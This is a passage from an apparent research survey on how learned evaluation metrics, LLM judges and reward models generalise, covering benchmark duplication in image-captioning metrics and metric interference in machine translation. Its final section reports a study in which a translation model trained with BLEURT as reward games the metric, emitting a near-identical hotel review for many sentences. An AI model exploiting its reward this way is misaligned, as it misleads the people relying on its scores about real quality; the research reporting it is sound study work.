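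| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Three of the four judges scored higher than the other fine-tuned judges on their own tests. The fourth, PandaLM, scored lower than the larger Auto-J. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so only the other two columns measure agreement with people.

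Much of Prometheus's drop in accuracy came from the task format. Its developers had trained it to grade one answer at a time. When it graded both answers separately and the higher grade won, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. That is still far below JudgeLM's 82.4%, so the format does not explain the whole drop.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for the task it is trained on. To test this, they trained three models on the same judgments: a language model that writes out its verdict, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size. Their accuracies on the JudgeLM test were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The three models also agreed with each other (F1 scores of 83% to 85%) much more than with GPT-4 (64% to 65%). The training judgments evidently mattered more than the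 model's size or its ability to write.

Fine-tuned judges also made little use of new instructions. Auto-J detected false answers with 58.3% accuracy when its prompt asked about factual errors and 59.6% with its usual prompt. In four tests where the wrong answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent, all the fine-tuned judges scored below 50%, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. The four fine-tuned judges date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are better evidence of how fine-tuning can fail than of how well current judges perform.

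### Training on many judging tasks

If narrow training causes the problem, broader training should reduce it. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on public judgments and preferences, answers to knowledge questions, pairs of responses in contrasting styles, and general instructions. It also varied the wording of the prompts. The table compares these judges with their base models, which were only prompted, and with two other fine-tuned judges.

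| Judge | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 |
| Con-J-7B | 52.4 | 38.1 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 46.1 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 88.2 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (prompted) | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 |

Con-J and RISE-Judge beat the prompted 7B model on three benchmarks but fell below it on JudgerBenchV2. CompassJudger-2-7B beat it on all four and kept its ability to follow instructions. It scored 74.5 on IFEval, which tests that ability, compared with 73.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.2 for RISE-Judge. Broad training can therefore avoid some of the damage that Huang and colleagues found.

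The larger judge's results are less encouraging, because it beat its base model on two benchmarks and lost to it on the other two. Two of the benchmarks also have weaknesses. JudgerBenchV2 treats the majority verdict of three language models as correct, so it does not measure agreement with people. JudgeBench draws on MMLU-Pro, which Zhang and colleagues also cite as a source of training questions. Some of the 7B judge's jump from 23.2 to 63.1 may therefore come from familiar questions.

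### Reward models on changed prompts and responses

Reward models, the judges that guide the training of other language models, usually learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, in which a person or another model preferred one response. Training fits the formula

probability that people prefer *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

where *r* is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a medical prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the preferences do not settle how scores for medical prompts should compare with scores for news prompts. A score advantage between domains therefore means little for such a model, and researchers mostly test whether it prefers the better response.

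*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a standard test, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy. In the original maths items, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from the formatting.

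They also trained two reward models on open-ended conversations, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra penalty whenever it gave a response and its paraphrase different scores.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary, original items | Ordinary, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
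| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Some alterations, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text, were artificial and inflate the drops in accuracy. Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 7 points in three categories and by 12 in safety. The penalty improved accuracy on altered items in every category except safety, which the conversations had not covered, but lowered it on the original items.

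A model that handles rewording well will not necessarily do well in a new domain. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two types of reward model trained on the same preferences. Implicit reward models use a language model's probabilities as scores, while explicit ones have a separate scoring layer. The implicit models were less robust to rewording than the explicit ones but did as well or better in new domains.

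Another test is to use new prompts. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are unpublished questions from real users, and leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. But models must also choose among four responses instead of two. A model that is right on 95% of pairs would pick the best of four about 86% of the time (0.95³) if its errors were independent. The change in format could therefore account for almost half of a 20-point drop.

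Trained models did well on this test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with 84.1%, ahead of two prompted judges from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). The same model did far worse when the prompts called for different styles. To build *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each task, then four prompts that each made a different response the right one. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork's model picked the right response 46.6% of the time, and the best of 24 reward models scored 49.3%; guessing would give 25%. Language models supplied the correct answers and people checked a fifth of the items, so errors in the benchmark could explain part of the shortfall.

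A reward model's improvement on one preference dataset can also disappear on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained larger reward models on labels from smaller "teacher" models and compared each with its teacher. A Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its teacher by 0.3 points on that dataset and by 4.7 on another helpfulness dataset, but was 2.6 points worse on a third. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so the study cannot show which difference caused the drop.

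Using a reward model to train a language model creates a further shift. The reward model then scores only that model's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs can be misleading (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). As training continues, the outputs also drift away from the reward model's training data (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025).

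### What prompted judges gain

Prompted judges avoid one cause of the problem. Nobody has fitted them to one group's ratings of one kind of text, so they aren't trained to reproduce that group's average score. Users can also describe a new standard in the prompt. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the prompted base models did almost equally well on both sets of questions, as one would expect of models trained on neither. GPT-4 did well on all four test sets in the cross-test, and GPT-4o's translation scores stayed close to human scores for news, medicines documents and plant logs.

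A judge can be equally accurate everywhere and still be poor, as the base models in Singh's study were. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared human annotators with four larger prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The judges' training data end between June 2024 and late 2025, so in December 2026 they are about one to two and a half years out of date.

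The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. Unlike Kendall's tau, alpha falls if one rater is consistently more generous, so it reflects errors in the level of scores as well as their order.

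The table covers ESA ratings from WMT 2025. Each cell gives the number of language pairs in which the judge agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other, then the number in which it agreed significantly worse.

| Judge | News (14 pairs) | Social media (14 pairs) | Literary (12 pairs) | Dialogue (2 pairs) | Education (2 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 / 6 | 2 / 7 | 4 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
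| Qwen | 1 / 7 | 1 / 9 | 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 / 11 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 7 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 / 11 | 2 / 10 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

Gemini was the best judge overall, but it was worse than a second human rater in 20 of the 44 combinations of domain and language pair, and better in only 8. None of the judges did especially well on news, so the table gives no sign that they favour the text type most common in WMT's history. It can't rule out such a bias, though, because each result also depends on how well people agree in that domain.

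Language mattered at least as much as domain. For English–Japanese, Gemini and Qwen agreed with people better than people agreed with each other in every domain. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges' alphas were negative, while people's were above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The instructions, which were included in the judges' prompt, required a score of zero for the wrong variety. People gave zero, but the judges gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

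Newer models or longer reasoning might do better. Almaghout and colleagues switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it low for GPT-OSS, and used a single prompt for each rating method. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, beat the learned metrics at WMT 2026.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

A domain is held out if developers used it in neither training nor tuning. WMT publishes the human ratings used to train COMET, so a tester can check whether they cover the test domain. Developers of the leading prompted judges do not publish their full training data, which could include texts from the test domain, published human ratings of those texts, or preferences that taught the model a particular idea of quality. Because the full data are unpublished, GEMBA's weak result on biomedical abstracts also remains unexplained.

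The WMT 2025 ratings probably appeared after the training data of all four judges ended, so the judges are unlikely to have memorised them. The 2023 ratings could be in the training data of any of the four. But even ratings published after a model's cut-off date can cover a familiar domain. For example, a model trained on news up to January 2025 has been trained on a lot of text that resembles the news of that summer.

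Private test data are less likely to have been copied into a judge's training data. Almaghout and colleagues also used an unpublished set of web texts in 70 language pairs. For translations out of English, Gemini and GPT-OSS agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so these two judges' results do not seem to depend on having seen the ratings. But agreement was low throughout, well under the 0.667 that researchers often require for even tentative conclusions. The texts also came from public web pages, so the judges may have been trained on the originals or many similar pages.

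## How much do repeated test items inflate a metric's results?

Outsiders cannot search a commercial judge's training data for test items. For image captioning metrics they can, because the human ratings behind the best-known ones are public. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, carried out such a search and found large overlaps between training and test sets. They then retrained two metrics without the duplicated items. The duplicates had inflated one metric's agreement with people on those items by about five points, and the other's by less than one. (Captioning papers multiply Kendall's tau by 100, so a point is 0.01.)

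### Three collections built on one another

The ratings come from three collections, each published with a learned metric. *Polos* (2024) introduced the metric Polos and the Polaris collection, in which 550 people gave 131,020 ratings of how well a caption suits its image. Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura considered the range of images too narrow, so in *DENEB* (2024) they extended Polaris to about three times as many images. They called the result Nebula and trained the metric DENEB on it. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduced Spica, a collection of 333,397 ratings built to train the metric Pearl. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) also used Spica to train the fine-tuned judge Rigel.

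Each collection's training and test sets hardly overlap. But researchers also test metrics on other collections, whose test sets share more items with the training data. Zhang and colleagues matched items by content because file names change between collections. They counted a test item as duplicated if a training set contained a pixel-identical image with the same caption and a human rating. The table gives the share of each test set that they found in each training set.

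| Training set | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (used for Polos) | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula (used for DENEB) | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica (used for Pearl and Rigel) | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Of the captions that the Spica training set shares with the Polaris test set, 96.7% have the same average rating in both. One caption has the same eight ratings in the same order. A metric trained on Spica has therefore trained on the answers to much of the Polaris test. Looser matching, which also catches re-saved photographs and captions that differ by a character, raised the large shares of duplicates by less than one percentage point.

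The 68.4% figure is a share of ratings. Only 32% of the captions in the Polaris test set are duplicated, but those captions have several ratings each, while most of the others have one. Polaris and Spica store every rating as a separate item, and researchers compute tau over these items, so 68.4% is the share that matters for the published results.

Three older benchmarks, Flickr8k-Expert, Flickr8k-CF and Composite, share almost no rated items with any of the training sets. Nearly half of the Composite items use an image from the Spica training set, but with a different caption.

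### Retraining with and without the duplicates

A metric might do worse without the duplicates simply because it has less training data. To separate this from memorisation, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of each metric on the full training set and another on a reduced set, without any item that occurs in an evaluation set. This removed 13.7% of Pearl's training items and 15.6% of DENEB's. They then compared the two versions on separate groups of Polaris test items:

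gain on a group = tau of the full version − tau of the reduced version

**inflation** = gain on duplicated items − gain on items with unseen images

This calculation is a difference-in-differences. A general loss of quality should lower tau in both groups, so it cancels in the subtraction. Memorised ratings can help only with the duplicated items.

| Metric | Gain, duplicated items | Gain, unseen images | Inflation | 95% interval |
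|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 6.45 | 1.20 | 5.24 | 4.08 to 6.42 |
| DENEB | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.76 |

The figures average three training runs, and the last digit for Pearl is due to rounding. Over the whole Polaris test set, removing the duplicates lowered Pearl's tau from 61.32 to 57.61.

The subtraction works only if losing training data hurts both groups equally. It may not, because the removed items resemble the duplicated test items more than they resemble the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a third version of Pearl, removing the same number of items as before, with similar scores and numbers of ratings, but keeping the duplicates. If the loss of similar data explained the result, this version should have done as badly as the reduced one. Instead, it beat the reduced version by 7.37 points on duplicated items and 0.18 on unseen images, which puts the inflation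 at 7.19 points. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 5.24, perhaps because two of the three control runs trained for longer than any run on the full set.

DENEB's interval includes zero, but a similar control suggests a small real effect. When the team removed the same number of items at random, which left most of the duplicates in place, inflation was 0.34 (interval 0.02 to 0.67).

There is no sign that sharing only an image, with a different caption, inflates results. Pearl's gain on such items was 0.07 points, but 84% of them had the lowest possible rating, so most pairs were either tied or easy for any version. Among items with higher ratings, the gain was 2.6 points for shared images, 2.2 for unseen images and 6.9 for duplicated items. With only 958 items in the shared-image group, an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

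### The gap grows with every epoch

If the gain comes from memorisation, it should grow as the metric trains on the duplicates repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues could measure this because Pearl's code saves the model after each epoch, or pass over the training data. The table gives tau on the duplicated items, averaged over all runs that reached each epoch. The runs with duplicates include those from the control experiments.

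| Epoch | With duplicates | Without duplicates | Gap | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.05 | 29.53 | 2.5 | 9 and 3 |
| 2 | 34.08 | 28.72 | 5.4 | 9 and 3 |
| 3 | 36.28 | 28.94 | 7.3 | 8 and 3 |
| 4 | 37.99 | 28.29 | 9.7 | 3 and 2 |
| 5 | 38.69 | 28.25 | 10.4 | 1 and 1 |

The final gap of 10.4 points compares a single pair of runs, so the 7.3-point gap after epoch 3 is more reliable. In the column without duplicates, more training on other captions did not help Pearl with these captions at all, so the rise in the other column is unlikely to reflect a better understanding of captions.

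On the remaining Polaris test items, every version stayed within half a point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 72% of those items belong to the shared-image group, where little affects tau.

The growing gap also makes a single published result hard to interpret. Hirano and colleagues stop training when tau on a validation set no longer improves, and they report one run. In the retraining experiments, validation tau varied by at most 0.5 points across the epochs of a run. The choice of epoch is therefore close to arbitrary, but it can change the inflation by several points.

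DENEB's gap also opened during the first few epochs, but it stayed below one point.

### Which models memorise

Cross-fitting measures the same effect without permanently removing data from the training set. Zhang and colleagues divided the training images into five parts and trained five models, each leaving out a different part. For every duplicated test item, four models had trained on it and one had not.

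effect = average tau of the models that had trained on the item − tau of the model that had not

Tau is calculated separately for each of the four models and then averaged. Averaging the models' scores first would cancel some of their errors and raise tau even without memorisation.

The team tried three kinds of model. The simplest was ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. The second was a three-layer neural network that used the same inputs, and the third was the architecture of Polos. All three took their inputs from pre-trained encoders, which turn images and texts into vectors. The encoders did not change during training.

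| Training set → test set | Ridge regression | Three-layer network | Polos architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spica → Polaris | 2.1 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Nebula → Polaris | 2.0 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Polaris → Spica | 3.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Polaris → Nebula | 5.6 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

In the most extreme case, the network's tau rose from 41.6 to 63.0 on duplicated items. On items with unseen images, where none of the five models had an advantage, the differences were at most 0.4 points. A linear formula also gained from the duplicates, but the networks gained more in every comparison.

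The first two rows help explain why duplicates inflated Pearl's results so much more than DENEB's. Spica stores a duplicated caption once for each rating, or 6.4 times on average, while Nebula stores it once with the average rating. The three-layer network gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula, but ridge regression gained about 2 points from each. Repetition seems to matter mainly for models flexible enough to memorise. The two groups of duplicated items are not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

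The share of repeated test items does not show how much a metric's results are inflated. For example, half of the Polaris test set was in DENEB's training data, but this overlap made almost no difference to DENEB's results.

### Effects on published comparisons

The papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel test each metric only on sets that share at most 0.1% of their items with its training set, so repeated items do not cast doubt on the main published results. Hirano and colleagues, for example, do not report a result for Pearl on the Polaris test set.

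The baselines' scores are more at risk of inflation. The papers on DENEB, Pearl and Rigel all compare their metrics with Polos on the Nebula test set, and 24.4% of that set is in Polos's training data. Zhang and colleagues checked the released version of Polos and found no significant inflation on this test set. They did find that the Polos architecture scored 1.69 points higher there when trained on the full Polaris training set rather than the reduced one, but some of that gain may come from having more data. Matsuda and colleagues reported 53.9 for Polos and 54.3 for the larger version of DENEB. If duplicates did inflate Polos's score, DENEB's real lead was larger than 0.4 points.

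Some newer metrics are trained on several collections. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that Polaris and Nebula share captions, so they merged the repeated ones in their training data and tested on the official test sets to avoid overlap. Overlap remained, because the Nebula training set contains 50.2% of the Polaris test set and the Polaris training set contains 24.4% of the Nebula test set. Zhang and colleagues found the same shares in the training files that Kim, Kim and colleagues released.

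*BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) also kept strictly to the official splits and trained on both collections. Its metric scored 63.2 on the Polaris test set and 56.7 on Nebula's. In November 2026, the month of the audit, the same team published a successor trained on the same mixture, *BEiTScore++* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026). Nobody has retrained any of these metrics without the duplicates, so it is unknown whether their results are inflated.

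It is also unclear how much repeated test items inflate Rigel's results, because Koyama and colleagues released only one trained version and no training code. Zhang and colleagues instead compared Rigel with a prompted judge. Rigel led by 2.2 points on duplicated Polaris items and by 1.7 on unseen images, and the difference between these leads was not significant. But the same indirect method detected only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so it could have missed an effect of a few points in Rigel.

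### One tau, two abilities

Even without duplicates, a single tau can hide what a metric is good at. About a quarter of the items in the recent test sets have the lowest possible rating, and in Flickr8k-CF almost nine-tenths do. Most of these captions do not match the image. Detecting them is much easier than ranking reasonable captions by quality, but tau measures both abilities with one number.

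Captioning papers mostly use tau-c, a version of Kendall's tau for data with many tied ratings:

tau-c = (*C* − *D*) / *N*, where *N* = *n*²(*m* − 1) / 2*m*

As before, *C* is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings, and *D* is the number it puts in the opposite order. Both exclude pairs with equal human ratings. The number of items is *n*, and the number of different ratings that people gave is *m*.

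Every pair that does count is of one of two kinds. Either one item has the lowest rating and the other does not, or both are above the lowest rating. Suppose there are *n*ₗ items with the lowest rating and *n*ₐ items above it, which makes *n*ₗ*n*ₐ mixed pairs. If the metric orders a share AUC of the mixed pairs correctly and the rest wrongly, they add *n*ₗ*n*ₐ(2 × AUC − 1) to *C* − *D*. The other pairs add *N*ₐ times the tau-c of the items above the lowest rating, where *N*ₐ is *N* calculated for those items alone. Dividing both parts by *N* gives

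tau-c = (*n*ₗ*n*ₐ / *N*) × (2 × AUC − 1) + (*N*ₐ / *N*) × tau-c above the lowest rating

The first term measures detection and the second measures ranking. Their weights depend only on the ratings in the test set, so they are the same for every metric.

For example, suppose people rate ten captions and give four a 0, two a 1, two a 2 and two a 3. Then *N* is 37.5 and *N*ₐ is 12. There are 24 mixed pairs, so the weights are 24 / 37.5 = 0.64 for detection and 12 / 37.5 = 0.32 for ranking. Two hypothetical metrics, P and Q, score the captions without ties.

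| | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs, right and wrong | 24 and 0 | 21 and 3 |
| Other pairs, right and wrong | 7 and 5 | 9 and 3 |
| Tau-c above the lowest rating | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Tau-c over all items | 0.69 | 0.64 |

P has the higher overall tau because it detects every bad caption. But a developer choosing between two good captioning systems should use Q, since both systems will rarely produce captions unrelated to the image.

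The best metric on the Polaris test set in the audit was a prompted judge built on the open model InternVL3.5. The weights there are 0.45 and 0.55, the judge's AUC was 0.967, and its tau above the lowest rating was 0.335:

0.45 × (2 × 0.967 − 1) + 0.55 × 0.335 = 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60

Detection accounted for about 70% of the metric's tau. Except for those that count shared words, all the ranked metrics had an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97 on this test set, while their tau on items rated above the lowest rating ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. Most of the published tau therefore reflects an ability these metrics share.

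Excluding the lowest-rated items can change which metric looks best. On Flickr8k-Expert, the same InternVL judge ranked 17th over all items but 4th over those rated above the lowest score. On the three recent test sets, CLIP-S, which compares the caption with the image directly, beat the word-matching metric BLEU-1 over all items but lost to it when the lowest-rated items were excluded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human references help BLEU-1 detect small differences in wording and completeness, which matter little when the task is to spot a mismatched caption.

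### Five rules and a new ranking

The audit ends with a protocol for comparing captioning metrics:

1. Rank a learned metric on a test set only if its training set contains none of the test items. If it does, retrain the metric without them or leave it out of the ranking.
2. Report tau both over all items and above the lowest rating. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric picks the caption that people prefer from two captions of one image.
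3. Compare metrics in pairs on the same random samples of images, and correct for the number of comparisons.
4. Train each learned metric at least three times, average the results, and explain how you chose the saved version.
5. Show how well people agree with each other on the same items, as a guide and not as an upper limit.

The last rule needs its qualification because the human benchmark is noisy. It compares each rating with the average of the caption's other ratings, and there may be only a few of those. Above the lowest rating, people's agreement on Polaris was 31.1 points, but three prompted judges reached 32.8 to 33.5.

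Zhang and colleagues applied the rules to 33 metrics. The table gives the ranks of six of them by tau over all items. The ridge regression was trained on Polaris ratings.

| Metric | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL judge with references | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Ridge regression | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Polos | 7 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| DENEB | 10 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
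| Pearl | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Rigel with references | not ranked | not ranked | not ranked | 2 | 1 |

Pearl's results changed the most. With its full training set, it would have come first on Polaris in 99.8% of the random samples of images, but without the duplicates it came 12th.

Prompted judges took the top three places on all three recent test sets. Rule 1 is hard to enforce for these judges because their training data may include some of the photographs and references, though Zhang and colleagues think it is much less likely to include the human ratings.

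Ridge regression did better than Polos, DENEB and Pearl on every recent test set, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, but it used a newer image encoder. When the team gave it the same inputs as Polos, their results were statistically indistinguishable on those sets. Therefore, much of a learned metric's agreement with people seems to come from the encoder.

Many differences in rank are too small to trust. Among the eight best metrics on each test set, paired tests could distinguish 12 of the 28 pairs on Polaris and only one on Nebula. The Spica and Nebula results are not independent, because the Spica test set includes nearly all of the Nebula test ratings.

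### A test without duplicates can still be a familiar one

Removing duplicates doesn't make the rest of the training data any less similar to the test data. The ridge regressions in the audit illustrate this. Zhang and colleagues trained the same formula on the same kind of inputs from two different collections.

| Ridge regression trained on | Polaris test | Spica test | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
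|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 59.5 | 61.8 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Spica | 57.1 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

The Polaris version led by 2.4 points on the Polaris test set and trailed by 2.7 on Composite, although duplicates had almost no effect on either result. Metrics therefore seem to agree better with ratings on data like their training data. However, the Polaris version also did better on the Spica test set, possibly because removing the duplicates took many of the Polaris ratings out of the Spica training set.

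BEiTScore++, a second example, predicts a range for each caption that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. Gomes and colleagues trained and calibrated it on several collections, including Polaris, Nebula and an older one called VICR. The smaller version's ranges contained the human rating for 97.6% of test items from Polaris, 85.6% from Nebula and 90.5% from VICR. On two benchmarks outside the training mixture, the figures were 82.8% for Flickr8k-Expert and 69.9% for Composite.

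Duplicates may have raised the metric's scores on Polaris and Nebula, but they cannot explain why it did badly on Composite, which shares only one rated item with the Nebula training set and none with the Polaris training set. Composite's raters may have applied a different standard, or its captions may have been unfamiliar. A search for duplicates would detect neither problem, so developers also need to test on whole domains kept out of training.

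## What if the system was trained or tuned with the metric?

A metric that agrees well with people on most translations can still overrate a system that was trained or tuned with it. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. It differs from domain shift because it can occur even when the subject matter stays the same. For example, a metric trained on ratings of news translations can overrate news translations from a system that was tuned with it.

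The linear metric from earlier, 0.6 × adequacy + 0.4 × familiarity, shows how this happens. Suppose a system produces two translations of one sentence. The first has an adequacy of 1.0 and a familiarity of 0, and the second has an adequacy of 0.5 and a familiarity of 1.5. The metric gives them 0.6 and 0.9. A developer who picks the higher score gets the less accurate translation, so the score is 0.3 higher even though people would judge the translation to be worse.

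Developers can use a metric to filter training data, to provide the reward during training, or to choose among a finished system's candidate outputs. Pombal and colleagues call the first two uses indirect interference and the third direct interference, which they expect to distort scores more.

### Filtering the training data

Pombal and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma-2B to translate, using 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version was trained on a random sample, and each of the others on the examples that a different metric had scored highest. The metrics chose very different data, and no two sets overlapped by more than 3%. In the English–Chinese results below, higher is better except for MetricX, which counts errors.

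| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET, no reference | MetricX, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gave its best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected, so a developer could make any of the three filters look best by choosing the matching metric.

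But in the other language directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), the model trained on CometKiwi's selection had the best result in 26 of 27 comparisons, covering nine metrics in each direction. For English–German, even xCOMET scored it well above the model trained on xCOMET's own selection (69.72 to 63.00). CometKiwi may have picked better data. Interference from filtering therefore seems real but weak, and differences in data quality can easily outweigh it. The experiment had no human ratings to show which filter was best.

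### Choosing among 20 candidates

A translation model normally uses greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word at each step. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the model instead produces a pool of different translations, and a metric compares each one with the others as if they were references. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average:

chosen translation = the candidate *y* with the highest average of *m*(*y*, *y*′) over the pool

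where *m*(*y*, *y*′) is the metric's score for *y* with *y*′ as the reference. Suppose the pool contains three candidates, and the metric scores A against B at 0.9, A against C at 0.7 and B against C at 0.6, in either order. The averages are 0.80 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.65 for C, so the system outputs A. The method favours translations that resemble the rest of the pool, as the metric measures resemblance.

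Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. The table gives the English–Chinese results. MetricX scores again measure errors.

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
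| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

In English–Chinese, the most extreme case, selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. In the other three directions, COMET rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points and chrF fell by 0.9 to 1.3. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of 1.16 points would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET was used for selection.

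A minority of sentences caused most of the disagreement. When Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from a larger and a smaller Tower model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones, the metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences and disagreed for about 33%. In most of these disagreements, COMET scored the COMET-selected translation higher and chrF scored it lower.

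### Is the gain real?

A lower chrF score does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models produce up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. To check translation quality, four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each setting on the 0–100 ESA scale.

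| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 |

Human raters saw large gains, especially for the small models. With 1,024 candidates, they rated the 7-billion-parameter model above the 14-billion-parameter model's single translations, whereas on BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) the smaller models never overtook larger ones. With 50 segments per setting, the exact figures are uncertain, but a rise of 23 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Selecting translations with a metric can therefore improve them a great deal, even when the metric's scores don't accurately measure the size of the improvement.

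Selecting translations with CometKiwi worked badly for Icelandic. The Qwen models were poor at Icelandic and often mixed in words from other languages, including Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, scores on all the neural metrics kept rising, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. More candidates gave CometKiwi more chances to pick a translation whose faults it could not detect.

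### When the metric supplies the reward

Training a system against a metric can exploit the metric's faults more thoroughly, because the system learns to produce text that the metric overrates. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models to raise the probability of candidates that a metric scored highly. With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff.

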